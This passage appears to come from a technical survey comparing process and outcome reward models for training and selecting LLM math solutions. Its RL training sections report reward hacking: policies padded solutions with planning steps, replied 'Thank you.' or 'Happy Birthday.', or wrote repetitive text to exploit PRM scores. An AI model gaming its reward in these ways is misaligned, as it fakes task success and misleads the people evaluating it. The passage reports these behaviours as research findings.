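A rough calculation shows why agreement is informative. Suppose each method finds the right place 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they choose the same place one time in eight. Both methods are then right for 36% of the solutions and agree on a wrong place for 2%, so the filter keeps 38% of the data, and 95% of that is right. Real errors are probably less independent, especially since both the completer and the judge were Qwen models, and the filter can't remove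 a mistake they share. It probably also discards more hard problems than easy ones, because both methods make more mistakes on the hard ones.

PRMs trained on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed about the same on 3 million unfiltered examples. After the filter removed half of the examples, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise that soft labels add, such as a 0.4 on a correct step. Eight endings also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the soft label will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time.

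Other groups got different results. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between soft and hard labels. OmegaPRM's developers found that PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70% of steps correctly, compared with 63% for PRMs trained on hard labels. They had removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer, and on the remaining questions a success rate may be more informative about the step.

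Zhang and colleagues then trained the PRMs they released on filtered data with hard labels. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge that helped label its data, and it beat majority voting on all seven best-of-8 benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini scored 87.9 with only a prompt and no PRM training. o1-mini's higher score suggests that a stronger judge would have improved the labels further.

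### Labels that a program can check

Proofs have no final answer for a program to compare with a reference answer, so the usual Monte Carlo method does not work for them. Proof software can check the steps instead, as long as they are in a formal language. According to Zheng and colleagues, FOVER gets its labels from Z3, which checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, and Isabelle, which checks proofs.

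*LeanPRM* (2026) extends the idea to proofs in ordinary prose by pairing each step with a line in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that software can check. A step counts as correct if Lean accepts the line. In one example, a proof requires a number n larger than an arbitrary N. The attempt uses n = 1, and Lean rejects the step meant to justify this choice.

Errors typically come from the translation into Lean. In another of the paper's examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line refers to the theorem by a name that the installed library doesn't accept. Lean rejects the line, so the sound step gets a negative label. An unsound step can also get a positive label if Lean accepts a line that claims less than the original sentence.

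Formal checking can also be stricter than human marking. *LeanPRM*'s labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench's human annotators accepted a gap in the argument unless it undermined the solution. A PRM trained on *LeanPRM*'s labels flagged an error before the human-marked one in 158, 236 and 379 cases at three successive checkpoints. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in standards, but it does not audit the early flags, so some may be ordinary mistakes.

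### Which labels still carry human judgement

PRM800K records what people thought of each step. A labeller could reject a step that led to the right answer by luck, or accept a sensible step in a solution that later failed. A language model judge reflects human judgement indirectly. People write its criteria and much of the text it learned from, but nobody reads the individual step. With proof software, people choose the theorem and the rules of inference, and the label records whether the step, once translated into formal language, follows by those rules.

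A Monte Carlo label measures only whether the completer, continuing from a given step, reaches the reference answer. People supply only the question and the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, the steps that lead to it get good labels. A nonsensical step can also get a perfect label if the completer ignores it and solves the problem anyway. The agreement filter restores some judgement about the reasoning, because a solution with such a step stays in the training data only if the judge also misses it.

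## Do step scores pick better answers than outcome scores?

A process reward model (PRM) trained on good step labels picks right answers to competition mathematics problems more often than an outcome reward model (ORM) does. The difference was too small to measure on grade-school problems. In these experiments, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a program used the reward model's scores to choose one.

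### A near tie on grade-school problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step scores with outcome scores on GSM8K's word problems. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the dataset's worked solutions and had it write 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. Final-answer error was the share of problems for which the chosen answer was wrong. Trace error was the share of solutions with right answers that contained at least one wrong step, which they estimated by having people read 200 such solutions from each system.

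The study chose an answer by adding up the reward model's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and taking the answer with the highest total. If three solutions ending in 42 score 0.4 each and one ending in 36 scores 0.9, this rule picks 42, by 1.2 to 0.9. The rule lowered final-answer error by about one point compared with taking the highest-scoring solution.

| How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error (range across raters) |
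|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The low end of each range counts only errors that both raters reported, and the high end counts errors that either one reported. Both reward models clearly beat voting on final answers. The PRM leads the ORM by about nine problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance, and their trace error ranges overlap almost completely.

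The PRM had also learned from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels, so they started the PRM from the weights of the ORM, which had been trained on roughly 680,000 automatically marked solutions. The near tie therefore shows that adding a few step labels to many outcome labels helped little. The type of supervision used for the language model itself also made little difference to final-answer error. With majority voting, the error was 22.3% after training on full human solutions and 23.5% after training on final answers alone.

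The paper's abstract reports a much larger improvement, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this does not compare step labels with outcome labels. An earlier system, Google's PaLM-540B, had the 14.0% error rate when prompted with a handful of examples. DeepMind's fine-tuned model reached 3.4% after reinforcement learning against an ORM, with an ORM choosing the answers. The matching system that used a PRM for both had a trace error of 3.8%.

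A system can also use either kind of score to decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions had the lowest PRM scores, final-answer error on the rest dropped from 14.1% to 2.7%. The ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction.

### A clear lead on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset. They had moved 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems into their training data, so they tested on the remaining 500, chosen at random. The language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. They also tested the reward models on 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which were published too late to be in the models' pretraining data.

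| How the answer was chosen | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The PRM led on MATH at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores highly. This is a small case of overoptimisation. The PRM did not get worse on the same solutions.

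Across the exams, the ORM beat majority voting overall only because it did much better on the AMC mathematics competitions. It did worse in calculus (69% against 80%), chemistry and physics.

The 5.8-point gap on MATH has a serious confound, as Lightman and colleagues point out, because the two reward models' training sets differed in more than the type of label. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, marked by an automatic answer check. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which has less than a tenth as many solutions, mostly convincing wrong answers that people had labelled step by step. The step labels may explain the gap, but so may the harder examples or people's ability to reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The ORM's larger training set may also have made the benefit of step labels look smaller than it is. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the ORM's training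 data didn't improve the ORM, which makes the choice of examples a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

To separate these factors, the researchers trained small reward models on the same solutions, up to 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. The large PRM replaced human labellers. One small model was trained on the large PRM's label for each step up to the first error, another on only whether the large PRM had labelled every step correct, and a third on whether the final answer was correct.

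The model trained on step labels was the best at choosing among 500 solutions at every training set size. The model trained on whole-solution verdicts used the same solutions and the same judge, so the step-label model's lead over it must come from labels that mark where the first error was. The whole-solution model beat the one trained on final answers, probably because checking only the final answer rewards flawed solutions that happen to end correctly.

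This comparison is much better evidence for step labels than the headline result, though it equalises the number of labelled solutions but not the work of labelling them, and an outcome label takes almost no work when the answer is known. Lightman and colleagues reply that most MATH problems have known answers but problems in harder domains often won't, so a person will have to look for the first mistake just to decide whether a solution is right. They also think their results are consistent with DeepMind's near tie, because in their data a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

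### Finding the first wrong step

A scorer can pick right answers without being good at judging reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests that judgement directly. The scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics training marked the first error, and the researchers dropped a solution if no three out of five annotators agreed on the same step. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall, so the test probably leaves out some of the cases that are hardest to judge.

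ProcessBench sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Among those with right answers, the share containing a mistake in the reasoning was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. If a scorer accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, about half the solutions it accepted on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, would contain flawed reasoning.

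The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean 2ab / (a + b) of a model's accuracies on flawed solutions (a) and sound ones (b). A flawed solution counts as correctly judged only if the model identifies the exact step containing the error. A model that locates 30% of the errors and accepts 90% of the sound solutions scores 45, not the plain average of 60. A PRM's predicted error is the first step whose score falls below a threshold. The researchers compared PRMs with general language models that they prompted to criticise a solution paragraph by paragraph.

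| Model | Role | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 19.9 |
| The same model after training on PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critic | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 87.9 |

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs do worse than the best prompted critics, especially on hard problems. That is true of the models they tested, but the PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters and processed each solution once, while the best open critics had 32 to 72 billion and used a majority vote over eight written critiques. In the two rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which share the same starting model, training on human step labels nearly triples the score.

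Specialised PRMs have since improved, and the Qwen team's later models scored up to 78.3. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over an ordinary PRM trained in the same setup, but the Qwen PRM still has the best overall result in its comparison. The paper attributes this to the Qwen model's much larger supply of step labels. A PRM trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

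Even those Qwen models scored below o1-mini, and reasoning models have become far better at mathematics since 2024. The strongest critic available today is therefore probably a prompted general model, but a small PRM costs much less to run.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

Generative PRMs write their verdicts as text, and some write out a check of each step first. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses three output formats: a yes or no on the final answer, a list of verdicts on the steps, and a list with an explanation before each verdict. Developers convert a written verdict into a score by taking the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" or "correct".

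Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, started from reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought. Without further training, these models were unreliable verifiers. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the ProcessBench score by 3 or 4 points. Some models tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000.

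The remedy was to fine-tune the models on a small set of written checks. The researchers had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 checks that were short enough and agreed with the human label on every step. The fine-tuned models, called ThinkPRM, learned from about 8,000 step labels and scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than ordinary PRMs trained on 712,000. ThinkPRM also beat the ordinary PRMs by 8% on a subset of a science test and by 4.5% on a subset of a programming test, although it had trained only on mathematics.

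The ordinary PRM in the main comparison started from the same reasoning model as ThinkPRM, so a stronger base doesn't explain ThinkPRM's advantage. ThinkPRM probably does better because it uses the base model's ability to write text, while an ordinary PRM discards that part of the network and has to learn checking from labels alone. Some of the improvement over the untrained verifiers comes from learning to finish and state a verdict in the required format, which may account for much of the smallest model's gain of over 70 points.

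Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, added a calculator of sorts. For each step, their PRM writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program and reads the output before giving a verdict. They trained it on 23,000 examples from the MATH training set, a small number that took a lot of computation to produce. They sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem, then 32 to 128 endings from each step to estimate the chance of success. A step counted as good if

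chance of success after the step / chance of success before it ≥ 0.8

A step that lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.45 has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, while one that lowers it to 0.30 has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. Requiring every step to raise the chance gave worse results. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs, and the researchers discarded about 51% of the solutions because at least one label did not match a language model judge's verdict.

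*VRPRM* (2025) criticises GenPRM's data as costly to produce. It trains a verifier for problems with images, partly by reinforcement learning, on 5,500 step labels and 40,000 examples without written reasoning. *R-PRM* (2025), another reasoning-driven PRM, says the shortage of good step-level data is still unsolved.

Written checks also let developers use more computation to reach a verdict, by asking for longer checks or averaging several. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM beat an untrained judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench when both had the same token budget. Zhao and colleagues report that when their models checked each step several times, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench and the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

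A smaller model doesn't necessarily use less computation, though. The computation a language model does is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it reads and writes. If a solution has 500 tokens and a written check has 2,000, two checks by a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one reading by a 72-billion-parameter PRM, and eight checks take about four times as much.

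### Using step scores during the search

A PRM can also guide a language model while it writes a solution, by choosing which partial solutions a beam search continues. If a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, a single attempt succeeds about once in a thousand times. If the model instead proposes four candidates at each step and a perfect scorer picks a right one whenever there is one, the success rate rises to 52%, and the model writes about as much text as it would for four full solutions.

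The result depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer picks a right step only 80% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls to about 6%. That is still far better than four independent attempts, but most of the benefit is lost because the search can't return to a path it has dropped. Scoring whole solutions has an advantage here, since the reward model scores each path after it is complete.

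In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after every step raised final-answer error by 1 to 2 points compared with choosing among finished solutions. Khalifa and colleagues had more success with a newer verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, which guided a small Llama model to more correct answers than an ordinary PRM or an untrained judge did. They tested on 100 MATH problems, so a lead of a few points is a difference of only a few problems.

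Later methods try to reduce the computation the search needs or make its errors easier to correct. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describes PRM-BAS, which prunes weak partial solutions, and SAFFRON-1, which reduces the number of calls to the PRM. CodePRM finds faulty steps in code and has the model repair them.

### Equal computation and models that check themselves

A PRM and an ORM of the same size use the same compute if each reads a solution once, so the OpenAI comparison between them is fair in that respect. Majority voting doesn't use a reward model, and reading a solution takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing it. A fair comparison with a PRM the same size as the generator would therefore give majority voting about twice as many solutions. That would probably not have closed the gap on MATH, where the PRM led by 8.6 points and its lead was still growing with the number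 of samples.

Verifiers that write out their checks use more compute. With 500-token solutions and 2,000-token checks, writing, reading and checking one solution takes as much compute as writing six. A developer could therefore check ten solutions or choose the most common answer among sixty. If 40% of samples reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 20%, the vote among sixty will usually find the right answer without a verifier. If 20% reach the right answer and 30% reach the same wrong one, adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely. Ten samples would still contain a right answer 89% of the time, and a good verifier could pick it out.

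Step scores can therefore help most on problems where correct answers are rare. In one example that Lightman and colleagues selected, only about 0.1% of the language model's attempts at a trigonometry problem were correct, and the PRM ranked a correct one first out of 1,860. The PRM also made mistakes on such problems, such as accepting a plausible solution to a probability question that had missed half of the favourable outcomes. A weaker PRM can do worse than a simple vote, as the Qwen team's early tests showed.

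Much less is known about language models that check their own work. The language models in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments weren't reasoning models, and neither were the twelve that wrote ProcessBench's solutions. A reasoning model often makes a mistake, notices it and goes back to fix it. Such a solution counts as a failure if the labels stop at the first error or if the step scores are multiplied together.

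An external verifier also has fewer mistakes left to find when the policy already catches some of its own. Suppose the policy and the verifier can each catch half of the policy's mistakes. If they do so independently, a quarter of the mistakes remain. If they catch the same ones, half remain and the verifier adds nothing. Overlap seems likely when the verifier starts from the same kind of reasoning model as the policy, as ThinkPRM would. The survey also cites work on Self-PRM, which found that reinforcement learning can give a language model some ability to score its own steps. The published gains from step scores may therefore overstate what a separate PRM would add to a current reasoning model. Measuring that would require comparing the PRM with giving the model the same extra computation to think for longer.

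## Does training on step scores beat training on outcome scores?

Training on step scores can make a language model learn faster, but experiments have not shown that it reliably produces a better model than training on checked final answers. Process reward models (PRMs) are good at choosing among finished solutions. Training demands more of them, because the model being trained keeps changing its solutions to get higher scores. Much of the work since 2024 has therefore gone into step rewards that are harder to exploit.

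### The case for step rewards, and why DeepSeek gave them up

An outcome reward is a single score for the whole response, so it doesn't show where an error lies. On hard problems, it may also be the same for every response. If a policy solves a problem once in 500 attempts and writes eight solutions per update, all eight are wrong 98% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from that problem. Step scores could still distinguish a solution that fails in its last line from one that fails in its first.

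DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide into clear steps. Judging an intermediate step is hard, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. And a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the PRM's errors. Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the training procedure. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for reranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

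DeepSeek's experience is some evidence, since few groups have trained at its scale. But its account includes no measurements from the failed runs, and the developers caution that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work. Earlier results were also discouraging. Setlur and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath* as finding that training on rewards from automatically labelled PRMs gave gains of only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models.

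### Adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If the rewards are PRM scores, longer solutions earn more. Twenty trivial steps that score 0.95 each earn 19, while five useful steps that score 0.9 each earn 4.5. This can happen even when the PRM makes no mistakes, because the trivial steps may all be correct.

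In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a related exploit in training. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores, which could be negative, as rewards. In one nine-step response, the policy spent three steps planning and six attempting a solution. The table shows the credit each step received from summing the scores and from a formula that gives low scores more weight.

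| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit when low scores weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

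The sum makes planning more likely and every solution step less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. The worst step and all the steps before it get that score as credit, and later steps get none. To approximate this without rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight:

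weight = exp(−r/T) / sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and T = 0.1, the middle step gets 99.7% of the weight. The weighted scores add up to 0.20, so the first two steps get a credit of about 0.20 and the third gets almost nothing. The nine-step example used T = 1, which spreads the weight more evenly.

Under this rule, the solution with twenty trivial steps scores 0.95 and the one with five useful steps scores 0.90. The trivial solution still scores higher, but only by 0.05, and adding more trivial steps does not raise its score.

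The researchers trained three language models on about 8,000 problems. They rewarded the models with answer checks, with the PRM's scores under the minimum rule, or with PRM scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer checks | PRM | PRM plus some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
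| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM and the answer checks did about equally well. Runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, although each step also includes running the PRM. Combining them gave the best results for all three models. The combination's five-point lead over answer checks on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, which has only 40 questions.

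These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the PRM-only runs look better than they are. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy began to exploit the PRM at training step 270, and finding the best earlier checkpoint requires problems with known answers. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text so far, without information about whether the response is about to end, so a harmless phrase with no mathematics can score well.

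Cheng and colleagues saw such exploits in every run that relied on the PRM alone, which supports DeepSeek's third objection. Changing how the scores are combined delayed the problem from step 25 to step 270, and adding a few answer checks reduced it further. But answer checks did not prevent exploits in another run, which doubled the PRM's scores. The policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates because neither the answer check nor the PRM penalised the repetition.

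### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues also use progress, the change in the chance of success that a step brings, as a reward in training. Padding then gets no reward, while five useful steps that raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.90 get 0.60 in total. The full training reward is the outcome reward plus the progress reward multiplied by a weight α.

A separate model, the prover, has to supply the progress estimates, because the policy's own estimates would be redundant. Ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the policy's own progress, which is the change in its chance of success from before a step to after it. Adding that progress again multiplies the learning signal by 1 + α without changing its direction.

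The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one, a gap of eight points. A prover that makes 16 attempts from each step, and succeeds if any of them is right, would succeed 82% and 28% of the time, a gap of 54 points. With 1,000 attempts it would succeed almost every time after either step, and the gap would nearly disappear. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the policy can still help, as long as it distinguishes between the policy's steps.

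"Rewarding Progress" reports that, in experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on progress rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy and five to six times better sample efficiency than training with outcome reward models. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the starting model failed to solve even with a very large number of samples. This suggests that progress rewards can help a policy find new solutions as well as repeat its existing ones more often. Training the progress model also takes many sampled solutions, so a developer has to weigh that extra sampling against the savings.

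### Getting step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new responses, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). It therefore avoids the step labelling that DeepSeek considered impractical, and the updates help the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes.

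The reward has the same form as in DPO, β log(π/π₀). A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its reward splits into one term per token. PRIME trains its reward model so that the total predicts whether the answer is right, then uses the separate terms as rewards to train the policy. If three parts of a solution have terms of 0.4, −1.2 and 0.1, the second part makes the total negative, at −0.7, which the logistic function converts into a 33% chance of a correct answer.

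The weakness is that an outcome label constrains only the total, so swapping the first two terms would fit the label equally well while locating the error in a different part of the solution. The reward model can learn which parts are wrong only from many solutions that share some steps and differ in others. PRIME also needs a way to check final answers throughout training, so it doesn't help where no reference answers exist.

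The survey describes a similar method, RL Tango, which trains a policy and a generative step verifier together and rewards both according to outcomes.

### Making each score depend on the earlier steps

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give step scores a precise relation to the outcome. For each step t, their reward model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at that step, given that all earlier steps were right. The step's reward is

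r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

The step rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of the probability that every step is right. Lightman and colleagues used this probability, the product of the step probabilities, to rank finished solutions, whereas here its logarithm is the training reward. A step that is certainly right earns zero and any doubtful step earns less, so padding can't raise the total. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, treating 0.95 and 0.9 as the probabilities that each step is right.

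| Rule | Twenty trivial steps | Five useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 19 | 4.5 |
| Minimum score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.03 | −0.53 |

Only the last of the three rules favours the useful solution. It could in principle encourage solutions with too few steps, though, since each step is another chance to lose reward.

In the experiments, policies trained on an ordinary PRM began to write long, repetitive text as their rewards rose and their accuracy fell, but policies trained with the conditional rewards did not. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives their accuracy as an unweighted average over six mathematics benchmarks.

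| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks alone | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The conditional rewards beat answer checks by 4.9 points without using reference answers during policy training. More than half of that lead comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 2.3 points. The reward model itself relied on reference answers, because it was trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset, whose step labels depend on whether sampled continuations reach the known answer.

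Zhang, Shan and colleagues also tested whether the probability formula could work without step labels. They trained reward models with varying shares of the labels that mark the first error, then used them to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem. With no such labels, the chosen solution was right 38.2% of the time, worse than a majority vote (44.8%). A tenth of the labels raised this to 47.6%, half to 55.0% and all of them to 56.6%. The formula therefore doesn't replace information about where solutions go wrong, but a tenth of the labels gave about half of the total improvement.

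### A theorem on how much data outcome rewards need

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps.

The main assumption is about coverage, meaning that the training data contain enough of the steps a good policy would take. Suppose a good policy takes each right step with probability 0.8 and the policy that produced the data takes it with probability 0.4. The ratio is 2 for every step. For a complete twenty-step solution it is 2²⁰, or about a million, so if outcome supervision needed the data to cover whole solutions, its requirements would grow exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues show that covering the individual steps is enough. The price is a polynomial factor, which for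 twenty steps would be 400 if it grew with the square of the length. (The square is only an illustration.)

They also prove that when a verifier or sampled continuations are available, the progress measured under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. Progress over a solution adds up to its outcome minus a fixed starting chance of success, so maximising total progress also maximises the chance of a right answer. Adding up the chances of success themselves doesn't have this property, because restating a question twenty times would get a total reward of 18 if the prover solves that question 90% of the time.

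The theorem is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that the choice of prover matters. It concerns which reward has the right optimum, while their experiments concern how quickly a policy improves with limited data.

The theorem leaves the practical question largely open. A polynomial factor can still be large enough to matter, for example if one method needs 400 times as many solutions as the other. The theorem also concerns only how much information the data contain, not how much computation a learner needs to extract it. Coverage may also fail on the problems where step rewards look most useful, because a policy that never finds the key step produces no data about it. Jia and colleagues infer that any observed advantage of step supervision probably comes from shortcomings in current algorithms, but even if they are right, developers still have to train with those algorithms.

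### A small model on grade-school problems

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report a much larger advantage for step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B (about half a billion parameters) on GSM8K word problems with GRPO and changed only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
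| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

A program, not a learned PRM, computed the process reward. It compared the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's worked solutions and rewarded the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Using a share instead of a sum removes the direct reward for extra steps, and without a neural reward model there are no learned scoring errors to exploit. The experiment therefore tests denser feedback in close to ideal conditions and provides little evidence about learned step scores.

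The process reward also drew on more human work than the outcome reward. It used every calculation in a human-written solution, while the outcome reward used one number per problem. Some of the ten-point gap may come from this extra information, regardless of when the model received it. The untrained model answered without writing out any reasoning, so part of the gain from 33% may come from learning to write it out.

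The ten-point gap is about five times the standard error expected from the number of test questions, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. This makes the poor result for the mixture with 10% process reward hard to interpret. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict, but an unlucky run could also explain it.

The abstract also credits process rewards with better reasoning, but the detailed results don't support this. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-only model's solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 56% before training. The process-only model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions. It had the lowest share of matching steps (64%, compared with 77% for outcome-only training), even though its reward measured matching steps. The mixture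 with 90% process reward did best on both validity (60%) and matching steps (84%).

Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final-answer error between step and outcome supervision on the same dataset, using a model 140 times as large. Step feedback may matter more for small models, which rarely recover from an early mistake, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

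### Choosing a reward for the task

For problems with known answers, it is sensible to start by checking the answers, because this takes little compute and is hard to game. Checking the reasoning as well can improve results. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics and engineering problems that shares only its name with the training method, includes an experiment in which the large language model GPT-OSS-120B also judged whether the reasoning was consistent. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. The judge was also far larger than the policies, so its verdicts may have taught them mathematics that an answer check couldn't.

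The same approach works for code when tests can check the finished program. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so a policy can't get the reasoning reward by writing plausible text alongside a broken program.

Written proofs usually have no final answer to compare, so a grader has to read the argument. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs and used the grades to train the model that writes them. The grader gives one grade to the whole proof, so there is no need to define a step and there are no step scores to add up. The model writing the proofs can still exploit the grader's mistakes.

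When fixed rules govern each step, a program can score the steps. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) propose verifiable process reward models for this kind of structured reasoning in *Beyond Outcome Verification*. These tasks suit step rewards best because they avoid both the labelling problem and the errors of a learned scorer. A program can still reward correct steps that don't help solve the problem, so the reward should also depend on the outcome.

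The evidence for agents, models that act through tools, is less clear. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips that meet a budget and other constraints. They compared a reward for complete success with several forms of partial credit. The last column gives average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions unrelated to travel planning.

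| Reward | Trips planned successfully, 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model | Other questions, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Credit for each constraint | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Credit for each full category of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Credit for each constraint, later success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

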